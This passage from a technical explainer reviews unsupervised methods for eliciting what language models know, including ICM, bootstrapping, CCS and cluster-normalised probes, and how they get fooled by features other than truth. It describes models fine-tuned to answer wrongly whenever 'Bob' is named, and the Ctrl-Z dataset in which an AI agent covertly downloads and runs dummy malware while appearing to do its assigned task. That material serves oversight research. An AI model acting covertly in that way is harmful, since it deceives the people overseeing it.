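The first set follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless", the second reverses it, and the third mixes the two. But the set that labels everything true has the highest score, because identical labels are easy to predict and four contradictions lower the score very little at this weight. The first set would score highest only if α were below about 18. With real data, maximising the score alone also leaves many contradictions, so the search repairs them directly as well.

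### The search

A dataset of 1,000 statements has 2^1,000 possible sets of labels, far too many to score. ICM therefore builds up one set step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled examples that a consistency rule connects to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
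4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and keep the pair with the best score.
5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by Δ, keep the new set with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and declines.
6. Return to step 2.

The last rule comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad steps early on so that it doesn't get stuck. ICM has to accept such steps even to grow its set. Every log probability is negative, so a new label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 at α = 50, unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. The search accepts a drop of that size 59% of the time on the first step and 2% of the time after 1,000 steps.

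The search can still get stuck. If the toy search reaches the second set in the table, with "harmless" reversed, every label is already the most likely one given the others, so step 3 never proposes a change. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a test of a bad start on TruthfulQA, in which all the initial labels were wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately, probably because later steps could relabel the few initial examples.

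### Comparisons with correct and human labels

The paper's main experiments used pretrained Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. The models judged whether solutions to GSM8K maths problems were correct, whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true, which of two Alpaca responses was more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man had written. The model had 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table gives test accuracy by the source of the training labels.

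| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM scored within about a point of correct labels wherever these were available, and 2.5 points above human labels on Alpaca. But each Alpaca training label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. ICM may have won simply by avoiding individual annotators' random errors. The comparison can't show that ICM avoids mistakes most people share, because the test labels would contain the same mistakes.

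*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, points out a different problem with the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule for this dataset uses the correct labels, because it requires two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their correct labels match. If four answers are all false and the model recognises one of them as false, the rule requires the other three to be labelled false too. Nobody could write such a rule for questions whose answers are unknown.

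The gender task is the most relevant one because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, so a model that copied them couldn't have reached 80%. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that the untrained model already scored about 75% with no examples in the prompt, compared with the roughly 65% originally reported. They suspect that the format of the original prompts, which ended in a stray space, explains part of the difference. ICM's labels may therefore have added only a few percentage points.

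Accuracy alone doesn't explain why ICM's labels work. In the original experiments, models did substantially worse with randomly altered labels of equal accuracy. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same with opinion surveys, where ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by about eight points on two datasets. Random errors contradict whatever pattern the correct labels follow, while ICM's errors are presumably systematic, fitting the pattern the model has found. This makes them easier to learn from and harder to notice.

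The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* demonstrates this with pairs of poems in which the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM was no more accurate than guessing. The failure is unsurprising, since nothing in the prompt indicated that preference, but a truth that the model represents only weakly could be equally hard to find. Wen and colleagues also list long inputs as a limitation, because many labelled examples have to fit into one prompt.

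### An assistant trained without human labels

Later work on Anthropic's Claude avoided the length problem by replacing the prompt with fine-tuning. The researchers split the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part left out. They then repeated this for the other parts. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one with the highest confidence and changed the rest to match.

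They used this version to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained a reward model on the labels. A reward model scores responses so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. They then trained one assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with this reward model, and another with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. They scored the results with a third reward model, from Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

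The reward models show a similar limit. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels were slightly better than the same number of human labels, but with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet they were worse on average. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Good human labels can teach a model something it doesn't know, which a search through its existing judgements can't do. The final judge was also a reward model, so the comparison between assistants shows only how highly that model scored each one, and its scores may repeat its human labellers' mistakes.

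### A cheaper method that does nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM apart to see which components mattered. Their main alternative, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, has no score and no search:

1. Ask the model to label a random batch of statements, with no examples in the prompt.
2. Put eight of these labelled statements in the prompt, half true and half false, and label a new batch.
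3. Put 128 labels from the second batch in the prompt and label the test questions.

They also made the labels logically consistent after each round. With this addition, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Even random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Much of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what the task looked like.

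Bootstrapping also takes far less computation. Each ICM step predicts every existing label again, so labelling 256 examples takes at least 32,000 predictions. On four high-end chips, this took hours with the 70-billion-parameter model, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Knowing when to stop would have required correct labels to check against.

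So directly maximising mutual predictability seems unnecessary on these benchmarks, although the original paper describes it as the most important part of the method. The two findings are compatible because bootstrapping chooses each new label to fit earlier ones, which tends to increase mutual predictability without measuring it. The balanced prompts also help to rule out the set in which every statement is labelled true, but they assume that about half the statements are true.

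Neither method clearly replaces a large set of correct labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points, while their unsupervised methods gained less or fell to near chance. They didn't test ICM at that size. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests bootstrapping on less favourable datasets built for the purpose, where it did much worse.

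### Why labels that predict one another are simple

A label that the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send to someone who has the same model. Suppose 100 yes-or-no labels follow a pattern that becomes predictable after the first ten. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to each of the first ten and 0.95 to each of the rest, the first ten take one bit each and the others take 0.074 bits each. The whole set then takes 16.7 bits instead of 100. Voita and Titov's online code measured description length in the same way, but with a probe in place of the language model.

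*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of these log probabilities, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. Coherence is thus the negative of the description length, and maximising it is a simplicity penalty on the whole set. This penalty measures simplicity relative to what the model has already learned, so a concept that would take millions of bits to define from scratch takes very few if the model already uses it. That can help both a direct translator and a human simulator.

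ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from description length, because it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. Suppose three statements are all true, but according to a popular myth they are all false. A model gives a 90% chance that all three are true and a 10% chance that all three are false. Given any two of the labels, the model is certain of the third. Both sets of labels therefore have perfect mutual predictability, and ICM's score can't separate them. Their description lengths differ, at 0.15 bits for the all-true labels and 3.32 bits for the all-false labels, because the model has to predict the first label without seeing any others.

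Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures favour similar sets once the model has seen so many labels that further ones hardly change its predictions. In the example, this happens after a single label. The remaining difference is small compared with the description of a large dataset, but only that difference separates the truth from the myth.

### A theorem about the best prior

Qiu and colleagues also prove a result about learning from N correctly labelled questions, drawn at random, together with unlabelled ones. Let P be a prior, meaning a probability for every complete set of answers. The learner picks the set with the highest value of

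accuracy on the labelled questions − √[(2 × description length under P + log₂(e/δ)) / 2N]

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Write L for log₂(1/δ), and let Q be any distribution over sets of answers, with average accuracy A. When L is much larger than the average description length of sets drawn from Q, the learner's accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least about

A − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) × [H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

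H(Q) is the entropy of Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P approximates Q. Their sum is the average description length. The published formula has the opposite sign on H(Q), which seems to be a slip in the last line of the proof. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because H(Q) doesn't depend on the prior. If Q is the distribution that produces the correct answers, the guarantee is strongest for the prior that best approximates Q.

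The guarantee is weak in practice. With 10,000 labels, an average description length of 100 bits, L = 1,000 and A = 1, the guaranteed accuracy is only 51%, about the same as guessing on yes-or-no questions. Qiu and colleagues caution that a method that maximises a lower bound isn't necessarily the best one, and they haven't compared coherence with other regularisers. The theorem also doesn't cover ICM directly, since ICM has no labelled examples and uses the two-way score. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with only a heuristic argument, that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to the method the theorem covers when the number of unlabelled questions is right.

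They recommend a pretrained language model as the prior because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. But most of that sample is text written by people. Where people make systematic errors, the best model of their writing is not the best approximation to the correct answers, and fitting the text more closely may even make the errors easier to describe.

### False sets that fit together

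An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that coherence can expose lies. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to difficult maths problems and wrong solutions meant to convince, then scored them with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The wrong solutions seemed more probable when judged one at a time, but the honest solutions did more to make one another predictable. Qiu and colleagues conclude that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. That conclusion is too strong, because the wrong solutions may have predicted one another less well only because they were wrong in unrelated ways.

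*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) separates these cases, using small models trained on data in which half the answers were correct. When all the false answers followed a single rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one in 47% of pairs. It therefore did not favor correct answers, and neither did larger models. With three false rules, the figure rose to 83%, but the correct answers' share of the total probability was only 42%. The correct answers won more comparisons because the false rules split their half of the data. A systematic error that everyone shares resembles the case with a single false rule.

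According to Qiu and colleagues, coherence can work if the truth has a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. Without labels, the search looks for the set of answers with the shortest description, so the truth must have a shorter description than every other set, not just the average one.

Survey experiments by Mahbub and colleagues show that ICM can easily find labels other than the true ones when the prompt favours them. Their prompts named a country or a political group, and ICM searched for labels that matched its members' opinions. With these labels, Llama-3.1-70B predicted the group's majority answer 81.9% of the time on one set of questions about American politics and society, compared with 81.0% using labels from the real survey. The method worked less well for some groups, with no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American independents. Where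 it did work, it found what people believe without any human labels. A prompt that asks whether a statement is true could retrieve popular opinion in the same way, and the resulting labels might fit together just as well as the true ones.

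## Features other than truth that pass the consistency tests

Popular opinions can pass consistency tests because people try, more or less, to keep their beliefs consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by reporting any yes-or-no feature of a question, even one unrelated to the answer.

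### A perfect probe for the number of letters

Take the feature of having an odd number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has an odd number and 0 if it has an even number. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability p⁺ = h and the "No" text the probability p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms of the CCS loss are then zero:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

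confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0, because one of the two is always 0

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h. The answer is therefore "Yes" whenever the number of letters is odd.

| Question | Letters | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is Rome in Spain? | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
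| Is gold a metal? | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is the sun cold? | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The proof uses only the fact that every number is odd or even, so it works for any other yes-or-no feature. This is because CCS scores each contrast pair separately. For a single pair, the probabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give zero loss, so all 2^N ways of answering N questions do too.

A real probe passes its score through a sigmoid and never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers this case, showing that any probe can be changed to report any feature without changing its consistency loss. The new probe keeps the old probabilities on questions where the old answer matches the feature, and replaces each p with 1 − p on the others. For example, if p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.3, they become 0.2 and 0.7, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the consistency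 loss at 0.01.

The original confidence loss does change, from 0.3² to 0.2², because it rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and corrected it by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.2 both times in the example. With the corrected loss, every probe has an equally good counterpart for every feature.

### What the theorems leave open

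The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them.

A linear probe for the number of letters would need a feature that combines that number with the final word, so that it reverses between the "Yes" text and the "No" text. A probe that only detected an odd number would give both halves of a pair the same probability, and the consistency loss would be 1. A language model has no obvious use for the combined feature, so a probe that reports the number of letters correctly on new questions probably doesn't exist.

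A probe might pass the consistency tests on its training questions by overfitting. A linear probe with 4,096 weights trained on 600 contrast pairs has more weights than texts, so it can usually fit any set of answers. More data or a stronger regulariser would reduce this problem. Features that the model does represent are more worrying, because a probe for one of them will carry over to new questions.

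### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues looked for such features in T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They trained probes with CCS, with PCA on contrast pairs, and with k-means, which sorts the differences between the halves of each pair into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

Their first experiment used film reviews, with contrast pairs that called each review "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of half the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The PCA and k-means probes had learned to detect the last word instead. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but many detected the last word with 100% accuracy and others didn't.

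The effect wasn't universal. PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still did well when the task was to identify a text's topic. T5-FLAN-XXL was generally more resistant, though some of its CCS probes also learned the last word. On T5-11B, the unsupervised methods were near chance at identifying topics even without a distraction. A supervised probe solved the task, so the information was present but apparently not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

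It may seem odd that a probe could find the last word at all, because both halves of a pair end in the same one. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by supposing that models also represent combinations of features. Imagine an activation with these values:

| Last word | Text that says "positive" | Text that says "negative" |
|---|---|---|
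| Banana | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 |

The activation is 1 for half of the "positive" texts and −1 for the other half, so its average is 0, and subtracting the average, as CCS does before training, leaves it unchanged. Within each pair, the two values are opposite. A probe that reads this activation is consistent and confident, but its answer depends only on the last word. Truth has the same structure, since a good review makes the "positive" text true and the "negative" text false, and a bad review does the reverse. The designer therefore can't remove every combination of this kind without also removing truth.

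In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, and then asked the model for its own opinion. On Chinchilla and T5-11B, the unsupervised probes followed Alice's opinion in most cases after a single mention of it. On T5-FLAN-XXL, this took about five mentions. On Chinchilla, the problem appeared at every layer tested.

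This doesn't quite show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end.

In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. It gave examples in which she identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, and so did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL.

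This result is hard to interpret because a probe that gives Alice's answer may be right about which version of the contrast pair is true. The two versions ended with a sentence reporting that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", and the prompt had warned that she wouldn't choose the company.

A fourth experiment changed only the wording of the instructions. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, and told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths. On Chinchilla, this made the unsupervised probes more accurate, with or without a preamble that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many misconceptions:

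| Method | Plain question | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the instructions don't seem to have added information. They probably made truth more salient. That is useful if the designer has labels to compare the prompts with, but without labels nobody would know that the plain question was a poor choice.

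### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features without having to know what they are. Their method, cluster normalisation, changes how the designer prepares the activations:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair.
2. Group similar averages into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" texts from each of them and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" texts.
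4. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

Truth has opposite values in the two halves, so it cancels in the average and can't determine the clusters, while the last word is the same in both halves and remains. The imaginary activation above is 1 for every "positive" text in the Banana cluster, so subtracting the mean of those texts makes it 0 for all of them, and a probe can't use it. The cluster contains both good and bad reviews, so the subtraction doesn't remove the difference between true and false texts.

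The method worked well on inserted words. These are average accuracies for Mistral-7B at classifying the reviews:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random last word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random last word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

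Laurito and colleagues' method barely helped with the wording of the prompt, changing accuracy by at most a point. They say it also can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

They also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. Only a few of Mistral-7B's CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion, although most were near chance at classifying the reviews. The company experiment failed to replicate on three models, where both kinds of normalisation gave high accuracy. How badly a feature distracts a probe evidently depends a lot on the model.

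Clustering can also remove the truth if all the answers in a cluster are the same. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of as few as five pairs. If each pair's answer is equally likely to be "positive" or "negative", independently of the others, a cluster of five has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only one of the two answers. The risk is much greater if clusters follow topics and some topics have mostly one answer.

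### Tests on less convenient data

Real datasets are unlikely to have "Banana" added to half of their examples, so Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested three difficulties that real applications might present: salient features other than truth, training sets in which most questions have the same answer, and questions with no definite answer. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters in most experiments.

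They compared several ways of getting true-or-false scores. Some used only a prompt, which contained no examples, randomly labelled examples, or examples labelled by bootstrapping. Others used random, CCS or PCA probes. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation with a supervised probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another. Prompts and probes given correct labels for the real task served as upper bounds.

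For salient features, they needed tasks where a second feature competed with the one the prompt asked for:

| Dataset | Feature requested | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths problems | Which of two solutions is correct | A professor agrees with one solution | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| GSM8K | The same | One solution has extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
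| GSM8K | The same | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR, statements about politics | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All but the PCA ensembles followed political leaning more closely |
| Civil Comments, from news sites | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All but bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely or more |

When the prompt asked for political leaning instead, every method followed political leaning, as it should. The prompt made surprisingly little difference on LIAR. This may be partly because a small model might lack the knowledge to judge whether a politician's claim is correct, whereas it can distinguish left from right by the wording. But without labels, a designer would have as much trouble noticing that the model lacked this knowledge as noticing that the method had followed the wrong feature.

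Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA in the professor experiment, which was a harder test of the method. One possible reason is that the professor gives a different number for each problem, so the activations may not form neat clusters like those for "Banana" and "Shed".

#### Mostly safe training sets

A designer who wants to detect rare misconduct will have many innocent examples and few, perhaps no, guilty ones. This is a problem for CCS and PCA because subtracting the averages also removes most of the truth signal when nearly every answer is the same.

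Canavan and colleagues tested this with Ctrl-Z, a dataset of sequences of ten computer commands. In the malicious sequences, an AI agent downloads and runs a dummy malware file while appearing to do an assigned task. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It was trained on the sizes of numbers and doesn't use the safe examples, so their proportion can't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set.

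Even the balanced results were poor, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute to salient features such as answer length. Another such feature in the dataset is the presence of commands written by a weaker model, which appear in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognised only these commands would have an AUROC of about 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, higher than almost every method achieved. A good score on Ctrl-Z is therefore not conclusive evidence that a method detects malice.

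As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse on maths problems when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. Surprisingly, they did about as well or better when every solution was wrong. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how strongly the model represents them as wrong, which would leave some variation to learn from after the subtraction, but nobody seems to have tested this.

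#### Questions with no definite answer

For the third difficulty, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with statements of political values, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and political statements something in between. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

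G is the scores on maths, P is the scores on politics, Var is the variance, and μ is the mean. Relative confidence is 100% if correct solutions score 1, wrong ones −1 and every political statement 0. It is 50% if the political scores are also split evenly between 1 and −1. It is 5% if a method only separates the subjects, with means of 3 and −3 and a variance of 1 in each.

No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60% on the 70-billion-parameter model, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Canavan and colleagues found that some unsupervised methods, including CCS, failed because they had learned to distinguish maths from politics. Bootstrapping failed because it ended up treating every politically liberal statement as correct, so it was as confident about values as about arithmetic.

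The first failure may have occurred partly because the dataset combined two very different subjects, which real datasets seldom do. The second is more troubling because a user who saw only a confident "true" would have no reason to suspect that the question had no factual answer.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, ensembling, combines many probes in the hope that some of them detect the right feature. They used 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. In one version, each probe votes on the training examples and gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of them, and −1 otherwise. The negative weight keeps probes with reversed outputs from cancelling out the others.

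Taking the consensus of many probes can work if their mistakes are unrelated, but a salient feature such as political leaning affects many probes in the same way, so the consensus may track that feature instead of truth.

The second remedy combines unsupervised training with easy-to-hard training. The simplest version adds the CCS loss on the hard questions to a supervised loss on the easy number comparisons. Another version weights each probe in an ensemble in proportion to e^(10 × (AUROC − 0.5)), where the AUROC is measured on the number comparisons. A probe that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. If the other 127 probes were at chance, it would still get only 30% of the total weight.

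The remedies helped in some cases, but Canavan and colleagues conclude that neither is reliable. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that tracked factual correctness on LIAR, but they had no such success on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, a component ensemble weighted by easy questions was less accurate at the maths than it should have been. Rescaling the probes to equal variance made the ensembles worse when a professor's opinion was present.

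The experiments didn't include fine-tuning, or the obvious step of using a rough classifier to rebalance the training set before applying CCS. The results come from two models released in 2024. A more capable model might represent truth more saliently, but it might do the same for other people's opinions.

### When the model itself is wrong

So far, the probes have gone wrong by reporting the wrong feature. A probe can also report exactly what the model represents as true and be wrong because the model is mistaken. For a false statement, there are three cases to keep apart:

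| The model represents the statement as | The probe reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| False | True | The probe reads something other than the model's belief |
| True | True | The probe may be reading the belief, and the belief is false |
| True | False | The probe is right, but not because it reads the belief |

Scoring answers against correct labels doesn't distinguish these cases properly. The first two score equally badly and the third scores as a success, though a direct translator would behave as in the second. Consistency tests don't reveal a false belief either. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia can deny the negation, accept a paraphrase and repeat the claim whenever asked.

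Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that models repeat when asked the same question again. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and randomly sampled 15 more. If all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong, they called the mistake a self-consistent error. This is a fairly strict test, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would give it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time.

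On science and trivia questions, larger Llama and Qwen models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be self-consistent.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well different methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

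| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Variation in meaning over repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Supervised probe, trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Supervised probe, trained on science | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Self-consistent errors are wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly, so a method that measures variation over repeated answers can hardly detect them. It scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors across four models and two datasets. The probes also did worse on these errors, but remained well above chance.

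A model may make a self-consistent error without believing it. It might always repeat a popular misconception while its activations contain some sign that the answer is wrong, which a probe could detect. But the scores would also fit a probe that recognises the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about the particular answer.

### Asking a second model

Different models often make different stable mistakes. On only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error did Llama-3.1-70B consistently make the same error. Tan and colleagues therefore built a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe learns to detect errors from the verifier's activations. The combined score is

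score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier

Here λ sets the verifier's share, and Tan and colleagues chose the value that worked best on a validation set. For the science questions in the table, a Qwen2.5-14B verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

How much of this improvement comes from the verifier simply knowing more? Tan and colleagues compared several verifiers for answers from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825:

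| Verifier | λ | Verifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best choice was to ignore the first model. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it elicits nothing from the first model. The 3-billion-parameter results are more relevant to a predictor that knows more than any available verifier. In those results, a weaker model can still improve AUROC, but only by 0.01 or 0.02.

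A disagreement between models also doesn't show which of the three cases applies. If the first model's probe accepts an answer and the verifier's probe rejects it, the first model may be mistaken, or its probe may be detecting the wrong feature.

### Many consistent sets of answers

The general objection to consistency tests is that rules about how answers must fit together usually allow many sets of answers and don't identify which one is true. Farquhar and colleagues note that Levinstein and Herrmann also argued, earlier in 2023, that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method finds the truth.

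Stronger rules allow fewer sets of answers. For example, ten unrelated statements can be joined in pairs with "and" to make 45 more. If the only rule is that a statement and its negation have opposite answers, as in CCS, the 55 statements have 2^55 allowed sets of answers, about 36 quadrillion. If each joint statement must also be labeled true exactly when both its parts are, only 2^10 = 1,024 sets remain. A probe for the number of letters would almost certainly break the second rule.

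More rules of the same kind would not reduce the remaining sets to one, because they don't determine which of the original ten statements are true. The sets resemble the beliefs of people who reason correctly from different starting points. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect better consistency tests to exclude features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of characters that a model can simulate. Real people contradict themselves, so a strict test might exclude an accurate simulation of a person, but it wouldn't exclude a simulation of the same person with the contradictions removed.

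One reply is that a probe can find only features the model represents, and favours the more salient ones, so it never chooses among all the consistent sets. Burns hoped that the list of truth-like features would be short. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities helps a model predict internet text. Neither side has counted these features. Salience often favours truth on ordinary benchmarks, which is why CCS works there, but on LIAR it favoured political leaning even when the model was prompted for facts.

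A few reliable labels could also distinguish truth from the other candidate features if they cover questions on which the candidates disagree. With 1,024 candidates, ten labels could be enough if each one eliminated half of those left. Randomly chosen questions are less efficient. If truth and popular opinion differ on 1% of questions, it takes about 300 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ, and that label must be correct.

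The easy-to-hard probe's score of 0.87 on Ctrl-Z shows that labels from an unrelated task can sometimes select a useful feature. But people are right about which of two numbers is larger, so those labels fit popular opinion and truth equally well. To separate the two, the designer needs questions that people get wrong but whose answers the designer knows.

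## Experiments in which the labels are known to be wrong

It is hard to find questions that people get wrong but an experiment's designer can answer, so experimenters make their own. They take questions with known answers, add mistakes to the labels according to a rule, and test whether a probe or a newly trained model gives the correct answers or repeats the mistakes.

### Models that err whenever "Bob" appears

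Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, which a conference published in 2024, put the mistakes into the models. They took eight open models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one separately on 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, which made 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt names a character. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it was Bob. These are four of the rules:

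| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if its first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes, if the author's first name is right |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

For 23 + 45, Bob accepts 78 and rejects 68. His mistakes are systematic errors, since anyone who knows the rule can predict them.

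Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the numbers or the population of the city. The easiest quarter of the questions counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes in one setting and tested them in another:

| Trained on | Tested on | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's prompts, correct labels | Bob's prompts | Whether the probe reports the truth when the model doesn't |
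| Bob's prompts, Bob's labels | Alice's prompts | Whether the probe keeps following Bob's rule |
| Alice's easy questions, correct labels | Alice's hard questions | Easy-to-hard generalisation |
| Alice's easy questions, correct labels | Bob's hard questions | Both changes at once |
| All prompts, no labels | Bob's hard questions | Unsupervised probes, used as intended |

Probes on late layers sometimes copied the model's output, so the experimenters used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, the cutoff was 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88.

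### What the headline figures mean

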